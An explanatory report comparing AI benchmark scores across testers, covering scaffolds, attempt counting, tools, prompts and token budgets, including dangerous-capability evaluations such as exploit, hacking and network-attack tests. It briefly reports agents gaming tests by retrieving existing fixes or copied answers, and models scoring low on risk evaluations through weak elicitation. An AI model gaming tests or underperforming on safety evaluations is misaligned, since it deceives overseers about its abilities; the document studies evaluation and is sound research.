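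On another group of tasks, in which the model has to crash a program, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with Naptime, but part of that gain came from more sensitive crash detection and a flaw in the test rather than from the scaffold. Project Zero also got 0.16 when it repeated Meta's test, and 0.32 after compiling the programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes memory errors cause a crash more reliably. Naptime raised this only to 0.36 with one attempt, but to 0.76 with 20. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs had an easy, unintended weakness, a check that crashed the program when it read certain characters. After they removed the check, the 0.76 fell to 0.55.

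The rise from 0.05 to 1.00 undermines Meta's conclusion about language models in general. It does not show that Meta underestimated its own models, because the model that reached 1.00 was OpenAI's and Project Zero published no results for Meta's models. It also does not show that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. The Project Zero team thought models still needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work.

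### RE-Bench counted in two ways

Google raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's RE-Bench score nearly fivefold by recalculating it. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the solution that the model starts from and 1 is the score of a strong human solution. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, writes in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) that Google first reported about 0.15, and later about 0.72 after giving the model credit for several attempts. Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, lists 0.73 and attributes the correction to a recalculation with METR's method.

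Google still wrote that Gemini achieved roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, and that it occasionally matched or beat the reference solution over several attempts. The old score fits the average and the new one fits the best of several attempts, so a different way of scoring the attempts probably accounts for almost all of the change.

Google's safety argument also stayed the same. Google ruled out a dangerous level of ability in AI research partly because of Gemini's "poor median performance" compared with experts. The median is a sensible figure for users who have to take the model's first output. But some RE-Bench tasks consist of making a program run faster, and anyone can time ten versions and keep the fastest, so the higher score is closer to what a user would get on those tasks.

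In its 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.2386 on a modified set of four RE-Bench tasks and described the improvement over the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), as within the noise. According to Stein-Perlman, the previous model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's runs and 0.51 in METR's on the same four tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for that model was about ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's runs.

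Anthropic warned in the card that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, and said it aimed to reduce them. Google gave a similar warning about its own scores. Stein-Perlman assumes Anthropic's scores were lower because its elicitation was worse. He says there might be a good reason for this but thinks Anthropic should explain it.

Google's recount suggests that the scoring method could also explain the gap. If METR calculated its 0.51 with the same method that lifted Gemini from 0.15 to 0.73, it scored the model on its best attempts, while Anthropic reported an average. A gap of 0.30 could then arise even if both organisations had run the model equally well. Anthropic says that for its autonomy tests it used tools, an external memory and prompts that it revised after studying failures. But the card does not show how much this helped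 on RE-Bench, so weaker elicitation may still explain part of the gap.

Newer models have made the dispute outdated. In METR's published run logs, as summarised on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, Claude Opus 4.5 has an average success rate of 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 has 97%. These figures count each run as either a success or a failure.

### Coding scores

OpenAI reported 76.3% for GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI measured 68%. Both figures come from gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, which cites a thread by Epoch AI and attributes the gap to the scaffold.

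Epoch AI's SWE-bench page makes two other explanations for the score difference unlikely. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its machines. Even if GPT-5.1 had solved all 16, its score would have been only about 69%. Epoch AI also limits each run to 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of text that the model has already processed, but it reports that models reach these limits only when something goes wrong, such as a model getting stuck in a loop.

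That leaves the scaffold as the most likely cause. In Epoch AI's version, the model takes one action at a time with a command line and two editing tools. Epoch AI has found that changing the scaffold alone can shift the older GPT-5's score on this test by up to 11%. But in February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It is unclear from the blog post whether the 68% dates from before or after the upgrade. If it dates from before, older environments or tighter token limits may also have lowered the model's score.

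The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, compared scaffolds more directly. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models on the test's 731 public problems in both the Terminus-2 scaffold, which offers only a command line, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent. It also ran two Claude models in Terminus-2.

| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex CLI | Developer's report |
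|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

Switching to OpenAI's scaffold closed more than half of the gap for GPT-5.4, about three-quarters for the mini version and almost all for nano. CAIS regards the Codex runs as a reproduction of OpenAI's results. A difference of 3 points, or about 22 problems, remains for GPT-5.4. Chance, hardware and time limits could all contribute.

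CAIS's measures against cheating could also help explain why its score differs from OpenAI's. After seeing agents look up the existing fix in a repository's history or on the internet, CAIS hid the history and blocked the addresses of GitHub, which hosts the code. If OpenAI's runs lacked similar protection, some of their successes may have been copied solutions, but CAIS presents no evidence of this.

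Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in CAIS's plain command line than in Anthropic's report, so an outsider's standard set-up does not always produce the lower score. The set-up can also change which model leads. GPT-5.4 is 4.3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the developers' figures but 6.2 points behind it in CAIS's Terminus-2 runs.

The number of attempts probably also affects one of Google's coding scores. Google reported 63.2% on SWE-bench Verified for the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 58% for the June version. According to a note in Google's card, its scaffold makes several attempts at each problem and has the model judge which is best (best-of-k). This selection probably accounts for some of the 5-point difference. The model versions also differ, but one would expect the later version to do better.

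### Pairs from 2026 launches

Scores in the developers' September 2026 launch tables differ more, and there is less information about why. For Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, Google copied Anthropic's score of 75.4%, but Marie found that Meta lists 68.3%.

On AutomationBench, another test of AI agents, the gap is much larger. Anthropic lists 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta lists 50.3%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic lists 19.6% and Meta lists 46.7%. The possible causes Marie lists include the scoring, the version of the test and the settings.

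Both models score more than 20 points higher in Meta's table, and Opus 5 stays ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. This pattern could result from a different version of the test, a more lenient scoring rule, or better tools or larger budgets for both models. A scaffold tuned to only one of the models probably would not produce it.

Meta had no obvious reason to inflate its rivals' scores. Tenten reports that Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 49.4% on AutomationBench, slightly below Meta's figure for Opus 5. If Meta had instead published Anthropic's figure for Opus 5, 26.9%, Muse Spark's score would have appeared almost twice as high as Opus 5's.

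An earlier pair of scores differs for a more obvious reason. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Meta's original Muse Spark at 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Meta reported 58%. *Life After Llama* explains that Artificial Analysis used the model's "thinking" mode and Meta used its "contemplating" mode. In thinking mode, Muse Spark trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 44.7%. Meta's figure would put Muse Spark well ahead, but that would compare its special mode with Gemini's ordinary one.

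Rescoring sometimes changes a result very little. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 74.72% to 74.01%. An improved check for cheating had found nine more answers that the model reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the test.

### Where testers agree

Epoch AI reports that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, match those from independent runs. Anthropic reported 78.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Google's model card, and Epoch AI measured 79%. For DeepSeek's R1, the figures are 71.5% and 69%. Google reported 83% and 84% for two spring 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 85% for the June version. Epoch AI has seen differences at least as large between repeated runs of one model.

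The two testers' scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro agree closely on GPQA-Diamond but differ by about 5 points on SWE-bench Verified. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with no agent loop, so the tester has few ways to help or hinder the model, while on SWE-bench Verified the scaffold affects the score much more. This suggests that the gaps on agent tests come mainly from the set-up and not from careless or dishonest reporting, which would presumably affect scores on science questions too.

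Two testers can also get the same score by coincidence. CAIS's result for Claude Opus 4.5 is within 0.2 points of Anthropic's, but a bare command line might have lowered the score while some other difference raised it. The close match for GPT-5.4 nano is more informative because CAIS used OpenAI's scaffold and also reported results without it.

Most pairs lack such a check. The second tester usually brings a different scaffold, prompt, time limit and set of machines, and may use a newer version of the test. The gap between the two scores then reflects all of these differences, plus chance. It can be smaller than the effect of a single setting if one difference raises the score and another lowers it. Project Zero and CAIS could say more about causes because they ran several conditions themselves and included one close to the original.

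The second tester's purpose also matters. Project Zero wanted to find out how much better a model could do, so it built a scaffold for this kind of task and scored higher than the original tester. Epoch AI and CAIS wanted to compare many models, so they chose simple scaffolds that would work for all of them and often scored lower than the original tester.

### The charge that developers understate dangers

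Stein-Perlman argues that developers systematically understate what their models can do, substantially and sometimes massively. His evidence includes Meta's exploit tests and the RE-Bench scores from Anthropic and Google. Developers cite dangerous-capability tests when they claim that a model is safe. But in these tests, a model may lack an important tool, give up too early or put its answer in the wrong format. Users can fix such problems after release, so a low score does not show what the model could do for them. Developers keep most of their elicitation hidden, and Stein-Perlman thinks the visible parts often look poor.

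He also objects that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Anthropic had once planned to count such a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, because a developer could probably raise a 10% success rate easily. In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used average success rates instead. The model solved an average of 23% of 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified over 20 runs, below the 50% threshold. Counting any success in ten tries would probably have raised this figure, but the average alone isn't enough to tell whether it would have passed 50%.

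Anthropic's elicitation was more generous in the cybersecurity part of the same card, where it used pass@30 for most hacking challenges and also tested a helpful-only version. So its elicitation was not uniformly weak, and its choice of statistic varied with the type of risk.

Stein-Perlman's case is strongest for Meta, where Project Zero showed that a different procedure could turn near-total failure into full marks. He agrees that the model was not dangerous but objects that Meta's tests could not have shown this. The RE-Bench cases are weaker evidence of poor elicitation, since a different way of counting accounts for most of Google's change and perhaps much of the gap between Anthropic and METR. The distinction between poor elicitation and different counting may not matter much to someone assessing risk. If users can easily make several attempts and keep the best, a single-attempt average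 understates what they can achieve, however well the developer ran the test.

A different objection, from a commenter on his post, is that benchmark tasks seldom require long-term memory or learning on the job, so high scores exaggerate a model's practical usefulness and some under-elicitation does less harm. This objection concerns what scores mean in the real world, and it would not make a badly elicited score accurate. Another commenter claims to have used Claude Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown security flaws and takes this as proof that its hacking scores were too low, but this is a single anecdote.

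It is harder to say how common large gaps are. Stein-Perlman calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that the public information does not allow a systematic analysis. A jump from 5% to 100% attracts more attention than two testers both measuring about 79%, so the known pairs probably exaggerate the typical gap. A fair estimate would need to include every model that two testers ran on the same test.

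Developers often report higher scores than outside testers on tests that help to sell a model, as with GPT-5.1, the GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding. On RE-Bench, which Anthropic and Google used to assess risk, the developers' first figures were lower than those calculated with METR's method. One would expect this pattern if developers put more effort into elicitation when a high score benefits them. But there are only a few cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception among the coding scores. The outsiders also used simple scaffolds on coding tests and more generous counting on RE-Bench, which could produce the same pattern even if developers put equal effort into both kinds of test.

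## Experiments that change the scaffold, tools or prompt

When two testers get different scores for the same model, several of their settings usually differ. A controlled experiment keeps the model and the tasks fixed and changes only the scaffold, the tools or the prompt. In one such experiment, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 44 points, though in others it made no measurable difference.

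### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Jason Starace, an independent researcher, published hypotheses and a plan of analysis before collecting any data. In the resulting experiment, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting until it answers.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one model plays three roles. The planner splits up the task, the actor carries out the steps with tools, and the rater reviews progress and decides whether to revise or finish.
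- Planner-then-executor, in which the model first writes a plan without any tools. A fresh prompt then hands it the plan to carry out.

Starace ran five models in each scaffold: Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from Google, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. The test used the GAIA questions with public answers from Level 1 (53 questions) and the harder Level 2 (86 questions). Starace planned three attempts per question for each model and scaffold, a total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished.

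Most of the missing runs crashed because Anthropic's software library could not read an error code that the company's interface sometimes returned for a web page. This happened mostly to Opus and Sonnet, and mostly in the two scaffolds with a planner. Starace therefore calculated the results twice, once counting the crashed runs as wrong answers and once leaving them out. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

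| Model | Level 1, crashes left out | Level 2, crashes left out | Level 2, crashes counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is Opus's 28 points on Level 2, where it scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater, leaving out runs that crashed. Counting the crashes as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, but penalizes the model for a fault in the software around it. Leaving them out is more reasonable, but assumes that Opus would have done as well on those runs as on the others. That may be too generous, because the crashes involved fetching web pages and so may have removed some of the harder questions.

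Small gaps in the table mean little, because the best and worst of three scores will differ by a few points through chance alone. GPT-5.5's score may not have depended on the scaffold at all.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, since they should need less help. On Level 1, the three Claude models fit this prediction when crashes are excluded, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from the weakest model to the strongest. But Opus already scored 83% on that level in plain ReAct, so it had little room to gain. On Level 2 the pattern disappeared, and Opus had the largest gap. A statistical test on both levels together found that the scaffold's effect differed between models, but in the opposite direction to the prediction.

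Starace also expected Planner-Actor-Rater to beat ReAct on Level 2. It clearly did for the Claude models when crashes were excluded, but for Gemini and GPT-5.5 the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Starace concludes that a model's family matters more than its strength. But the experiment included only one model each from Google and OpenAI, so it can't show whether their results are typical of their families.

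One of the experiment's two serious weaknesses is that the ReAct scaffold had different tools from the other two. Starace had planned to give all three the same set, but ReAct kept the test software's default tools, including a browser that stays open between steps. The other two had a search tool and a text editor instead. Opus's 28-point gain from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater could therefore come from the planning, the tools or both. Opus gained about as much with the other planning scaffold, which fits either explanation.

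Only the two planning scaffolds allow a clean comparison, and the difference between them varies by model. On Level 2, Gemini scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater, using identical tools. GPT-5.5's scores on Level 1 were within a point of each other. Haiku scored only 22.6% on Level 1 with planner-then-executor and did clearly better with both other scaffolds. The structure of the loop alone can therefore affect scores, though the evidence for this is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

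The other weakness is that Starace turned reasoning off for every model, contrary to the original plan, because its cost was hard to predict. This treats the models equally, but developers usually report scores with reasoning on. A model that reasons before each step may already plan, so a scaffold that forces it to write a plan may add less.

### The largest gap

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce published research. The model receives a paper's code and data, and must get the code running and report a particular result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues corrected errors in the test and ran three models on the new 39-task version. They used each developer's own coding agent; OpenCode, an open-source agent; and CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for this benchmark.

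| Model | Developer's own agent | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower with CORE-Agent than with Codex CLI at the same reasoning effort. Each task is worth 2.6 points, so the scores are imprecise, but a difference of 17 tasks is too large to be due to chance. CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 led by almost 50 points when both models used CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead when each model used its own developer's agent.

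The comparisons for the Claude models are harder to interpret. Nadgir and colleagues ran both models with reasoning on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent, so the effects of scaffold and reasoning can't be separated. Even so, Opus 4.6 solved everything without extra reasoning.

A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of this difference is chance, since results also vary between repeated runs in a single scaffold. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds, so GPT-5.4's score of 51.3% in CORE-Agent was far below the limit of its ability.

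Larger studies also found that the best scaffold depends on the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On a web navigation test, Claude models did better in BrowserUse, which controls the browser through automation software, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared scaffolds designed for one benchmark with a general one they had built for several. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on the original CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, though the general one was usually cheaper. The specialised scaffold on CORE-Bench was CORE-Agent, which did so badly with GPT-5.4 a year later, so a scaffold that suits one generation of models may not suit the next.

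Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold shifted scores on the full SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch AI thinks scaffolds matter especially for weaker models, but Starace's results suggest that this doesn't hold everywhere.

*GameLogicBench* (2026), a newer test in which agents program the behaviour of video games, shows an effect of similar size. Qwen-3.8-Max solved between 26.4% and 44.4% of the tasks, depending on whether it ran in Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. All runs used high effort and a limit of one hour per task.

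### Experiments that found little difference

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, expected scaffolds to matter and found that they mainly affected cost. They ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source coding agents on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, which extends Terminal-Bench. Every run had a 15-minute time limit and nearly the same instructions.

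| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The pass rates for one model are at most 8 points apart, a gap that could be due to chance. A separate count of failures in the paper implies slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points. With 50 tasks and one run of each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points. It rules out a gap as large as GPT-5.4's on CORE-Bench, but not one as small as Gemini's on GAIA.

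OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each solved task, although it took only slightly more turns. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the agents count tokens, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for a model that has to process its instructions and earlier work again every turn.

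METR tested the common suspicion that its own plain scaffolds hold models back. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and a scaffold called Triframe, and compared the results. In Triframe, copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one.

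Neither of the commercial products, Claude Code and Codex, did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to measure the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Earlier trials with other models had given similar results.

METR checked whether technical problems had held the products back. It read the runs in which they did much worse, and rescored some correct answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the time horizon. However, METR's adaptations of the products were still somewhat rough, and a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might have done better there.

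In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. So METR compared each product with what appears to be the better of the two scaffolds for that model. The result therefore also doesn't show that the choice of scaffold is unimportant.

### How a scaffold changes the outcome

The logs of these experiments show several points in a run at which the scaffold can help or hinder the model.

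To use a scaffold's tools, a model has to write commands in the exact format the scaffold defines, and developers train their models with some formats more than others. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that some models often failed to call the tools correctly in an early version of Epoch AI's set-up, which ended the attempt. Brand and Denain measured 33% for a version of DeepSeek's R1, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed steps. The two scores come from different testers, so other settings may also have contributed to the gap.

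Newer models handle unfamiliar tools better but still often make mistakes. In the 2025 logs that Kapoor and colleagues examined, almost every run on two of three benchmarks contained at least one failed tool call. Models can recover from most such errors if the scaffold returns a clear error message and lets them try again.

The scaffold also determines what the model sees. Goose puts a list of the project's files into the prompt at the start, while OpenCode leaves the model to look for them. SWE-Agent, an older scaffold, shows only 100 lines of a file at a time. Showing less saves tokens and keeps out irrelevant text, but the model may miss the line it needs. In some of Starace's runs, the text grew longer than the model could read at once, and the software deleted the oldest tool results first. If a deleted result contained a fact the model needed, the model would have to find it again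 or do without.

The scaffold also affects whether a model reads its answer from text or from an image. On CORE-Bench, the answer is often a number that appears both in the program's text output and in a chart. GPT-5.4 read the answer from an image in 1% of runs in Codex CLI and 56% of runs in CORE-Agent. Answers read from images were right 93% of the time when the original code had run properly, but only about half the time when the model had given up on the code and fallen back on an existing image.

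Perhaps the largest differences arise when something goes wrong. In one CORE-Bench task, the program crashed in Codex CLI because a file path was too long. GPT-5.4 found the cause, changed one setting and reran the program successfully. In CORE-Agent, the same model found the data folder empty because the links to the data were broken. It searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 also encountered broken links in CORE-Agent, but it replaced them and solved the task.

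This example matches a wider pattern. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the original code and 68% of the time when they rewrote it from scratch. The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, which suggests it wasn't exaggerated by hard tasks forcing more rewrites. Agents chose repairs 82% of the time in Codex CLI, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent.

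On GAIA's Level 2, the models also recovered from tool errors more often in the planning scaffolds than in ReAct. Of the runs with at least one tool error, 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% in planner-then-executor still ended in a correct answer, compared with 38% in ReAct. The rater may have caught errors, or a written plan may have helped the model carry on after a failed step, but Starace tested neither explanation. The tools also differed, and a browser error may be harder to recover from than a search tool error. ReAct runs also needed 22 tool calls on average, compared with 6 for planner-then-executor, so they had more chances to go wrong.

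Finally, a run has to stop at the right time. The agents that Vats and Golev tested failed in different ways, with similar patterns for both models. In Goose, a stuck model tended to stop without committing to a wrong solution. In OpenHands-SDK, it more often submitted something plausible but wrong, or used up its 40 turns. OpenCode's runs often hit the time limit, and some of its turns neither changed a file nor issued a new command.

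METR saw some runs end oddly in Codex and Claude Code, commercial products designed mainly for working with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a short report offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks prompting the agents not to give up early could moderately improve their results.

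### Access to tools

A tester can also keep the scaffold and add or remove tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 gained about 4 points from tools, and two earlier Anthropic models gained more:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

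The figures for Mythos Preview come from an online summary of its system card, and those for Mythos 5 from a forum post that lists Anthropic's results. Over these five months, the scores without tools rose by 4 points while the scores with tools barely changed. A reader who saw only one set of scores could conclude that the models were improving steadily or that they had stalled, depending on the set. Anthropic later reported a higher score with tools, 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in November.

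A "with tools" setting can change more than the tools available. Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code, but it could also use up to 3 million tokens per question, with the scaffold condensing earlier text every 50,000 tokens. Part of its 7.9-point gain may therefore come from working longer on each question. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the test, had another model check the transcripts for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. A weaker filter would probably have made the gain from tools look larger, because the model could have looked up some of the answers.

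Humanity's Last Exam consists mostly of questions that an expert could answer by thinking, which limits how much tools can help. Tools may matter more for work with documents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 passed 29.8% under strict grading on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks with real PDF files. He also reports 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools. These two higher scores may use more lenient grading, so the scaffold and tools may not explain the whole rise from 29.8%.

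### Prompt wording

The wording of the prompt now seems to matter little on plain question-and-answer tests. The spread of 74% to 80% that Epoch AI found on GPQA-Diamond was not statistically significant. The test has only 198 questions, so a score of 77% from a single run has a standard error of about 3 points, and a 6-point spread could easily arise by chance. Prompts may still have an effect that was too small for this test to detect.

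In an agent task, one instruction can affect dozens of later steps, and its effect can be much larger. In the best case, the single sentence that Project Zero added to its prompt more than doubled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score. The model was small and dated from 2024, and the original prompt left out the purpose of the task, so this result is closer to an extreme case than a typical one.

A scaffold's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells the agent to return an empty answer if it can't find the information. The scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used told it to write an answer anyway and mark the task as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they were not answering, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer. The benchmark also tells agents not to guess, which led Claude Opus 4.1 to sometimes withhold an answer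 it wasn't sure enough of, even after finding the right information. Kapoor and colleagues did not rerun the test with better wording, so it is unknown how many points the models lost.

A prompt can also raise a score illegitimately. Kapoor and colleagues found that the prompt in one scaffold for a customer-service test included worked examples taken from the test itself. They discovered the leak only after paying for the runs, and excluded the results.

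### Why some gaps are large and others small

The experiments' results conflict less than their headline numbers make it seem, because each experiment tested a different kind of scaffold change. Starace changed the loop and, for one scaffold, the tools. Vats and Golev gave all three agents nearly the same instructions, which removed one of the usual differences between scaffolds. METR compared commercial products with scaffolds it had already used for many models, and corrected technical faults before drawing conclusions.

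Faults in the scaffold may explain much of the disagreement. All the scaffolds that Vats and Golev tested let the model run commands, read the results and try again. Once a scaffold does this reliably, a capable model can probably make up for many differences in design, though it uses more tokens. The very large gap on CORE-Bench arose in a scaffold where some tasks began with broken links and GPT-5.4 often gave up on the original code. Nadgir and colleagues do not report how many of its 19 failures began with broken links, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

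Gemini's two planning scaffolds on GAIA had the same tools and no reported faults, yet their scores differed by 11 points, so breakdowns can't explain every gap. The fit between model and scaffold also seems to matter. On GameLogicBench, Qwen-3.8-Max's score varied by 18 points across three scaffolds, two of which were products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built around their own models. The older Qwen 3.6 Plus's score varied by only 2 points across three agents that were not made for any one developer's models. The models and tests differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also used three scaffolds that were not made for one developer's models, and reported spreads of 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points for three open models.

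A scaffold also has little effect when a model already scores near 100% or lacks the skill the tasks require. Starace expected planning to help most with questions that involve reading files, but Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered every such question on Level 2 correctly with ReAct. Haiku did so poorly on documents that a plan could hardly help.

The large effects are less typical than they look because they are the largest of several results. Starace's 28-point gap is the largest of ten, one for each combination of model and level. Epoch AI's figures are also maximums, and Nadgir and colleagues highlight the widest gap among their three models.

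Researchers could settle much of this fairly cheaply by rerunning GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent with the broken links repaired, and Opus 4.7 on GAIA with reasoning switched on and the same tools in all three scaffolds. If the gaps shrank to a few points, faults and unequal tools would explain most of the large effects. If they stayed above 20 points, scaffold design would matter far more than the results from METR and from Vats and Golev suggest.

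## Experiments that change the token budget, time limit or number of attempts

A tester can also keep the scaffold fixed and change only how long a model works and how many answers it may submit. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models far more tokens than usual. Scores rose by about 12 points on two tests and hardly at all on some others.

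### The AISI study

The main experiment compared three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), dating from May 2025 to March 2026. It ran all six models on the same five tests, including FrontierMath and HealthBench. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. HealthBench consists of medical conversations, which a second model grades against criteria written by physicians.

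McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier results from two hacking tests. Ten models attempted a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The study covers 12 models in all.

| Test | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 5 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 100 | 10 million |
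| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 30 million |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | 1 | 100 million |

In the main experiment, every model ran in the same ReAct scaffold, with a command line and Python for the software and mathematics tests and no tools for the other two. The scaffold summarised old text, and the model could keep submitting new answers. Half of the runs gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and the rest gave none. The design had five runs per task in each condition, for a total of 23,880 runs.

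A model that can't find a new answer may keep submitting the same one until it runs out of tokens. To prevent this, a second model compared the latest submissions whenever there were three or more in a row, and ended the run if they all meant the same thing.

### How to read a scaling curve

A scaling curve shows the share of runs that have solved their task by the time they have used t tokens. For N runs, the formula is

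S(t) = (1/N) × Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

Here, s_i is 1 if run i ever submits a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and κ_i is the number of tokens the run had used when it first submitted one. The term 1(κ_i ≤ t) equals 1 if the first correct answer came within t tokens and 0 otherwise. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, s_i is the run's best score.

Suppose a model attempts a task five times, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run. Three runs succeed, after 300,000, 800,000 and 6 million tokens. The curve of success rate against token budget rises to 20% at 300,000 tokens, 40% at 800,000 and 60% at 6 million. A tester who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would report 40%.

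One set of long runs therefore also gives a score for every smaller budget. This assumes the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, but a model told it had few tokens left might submit a rough answer earlier.

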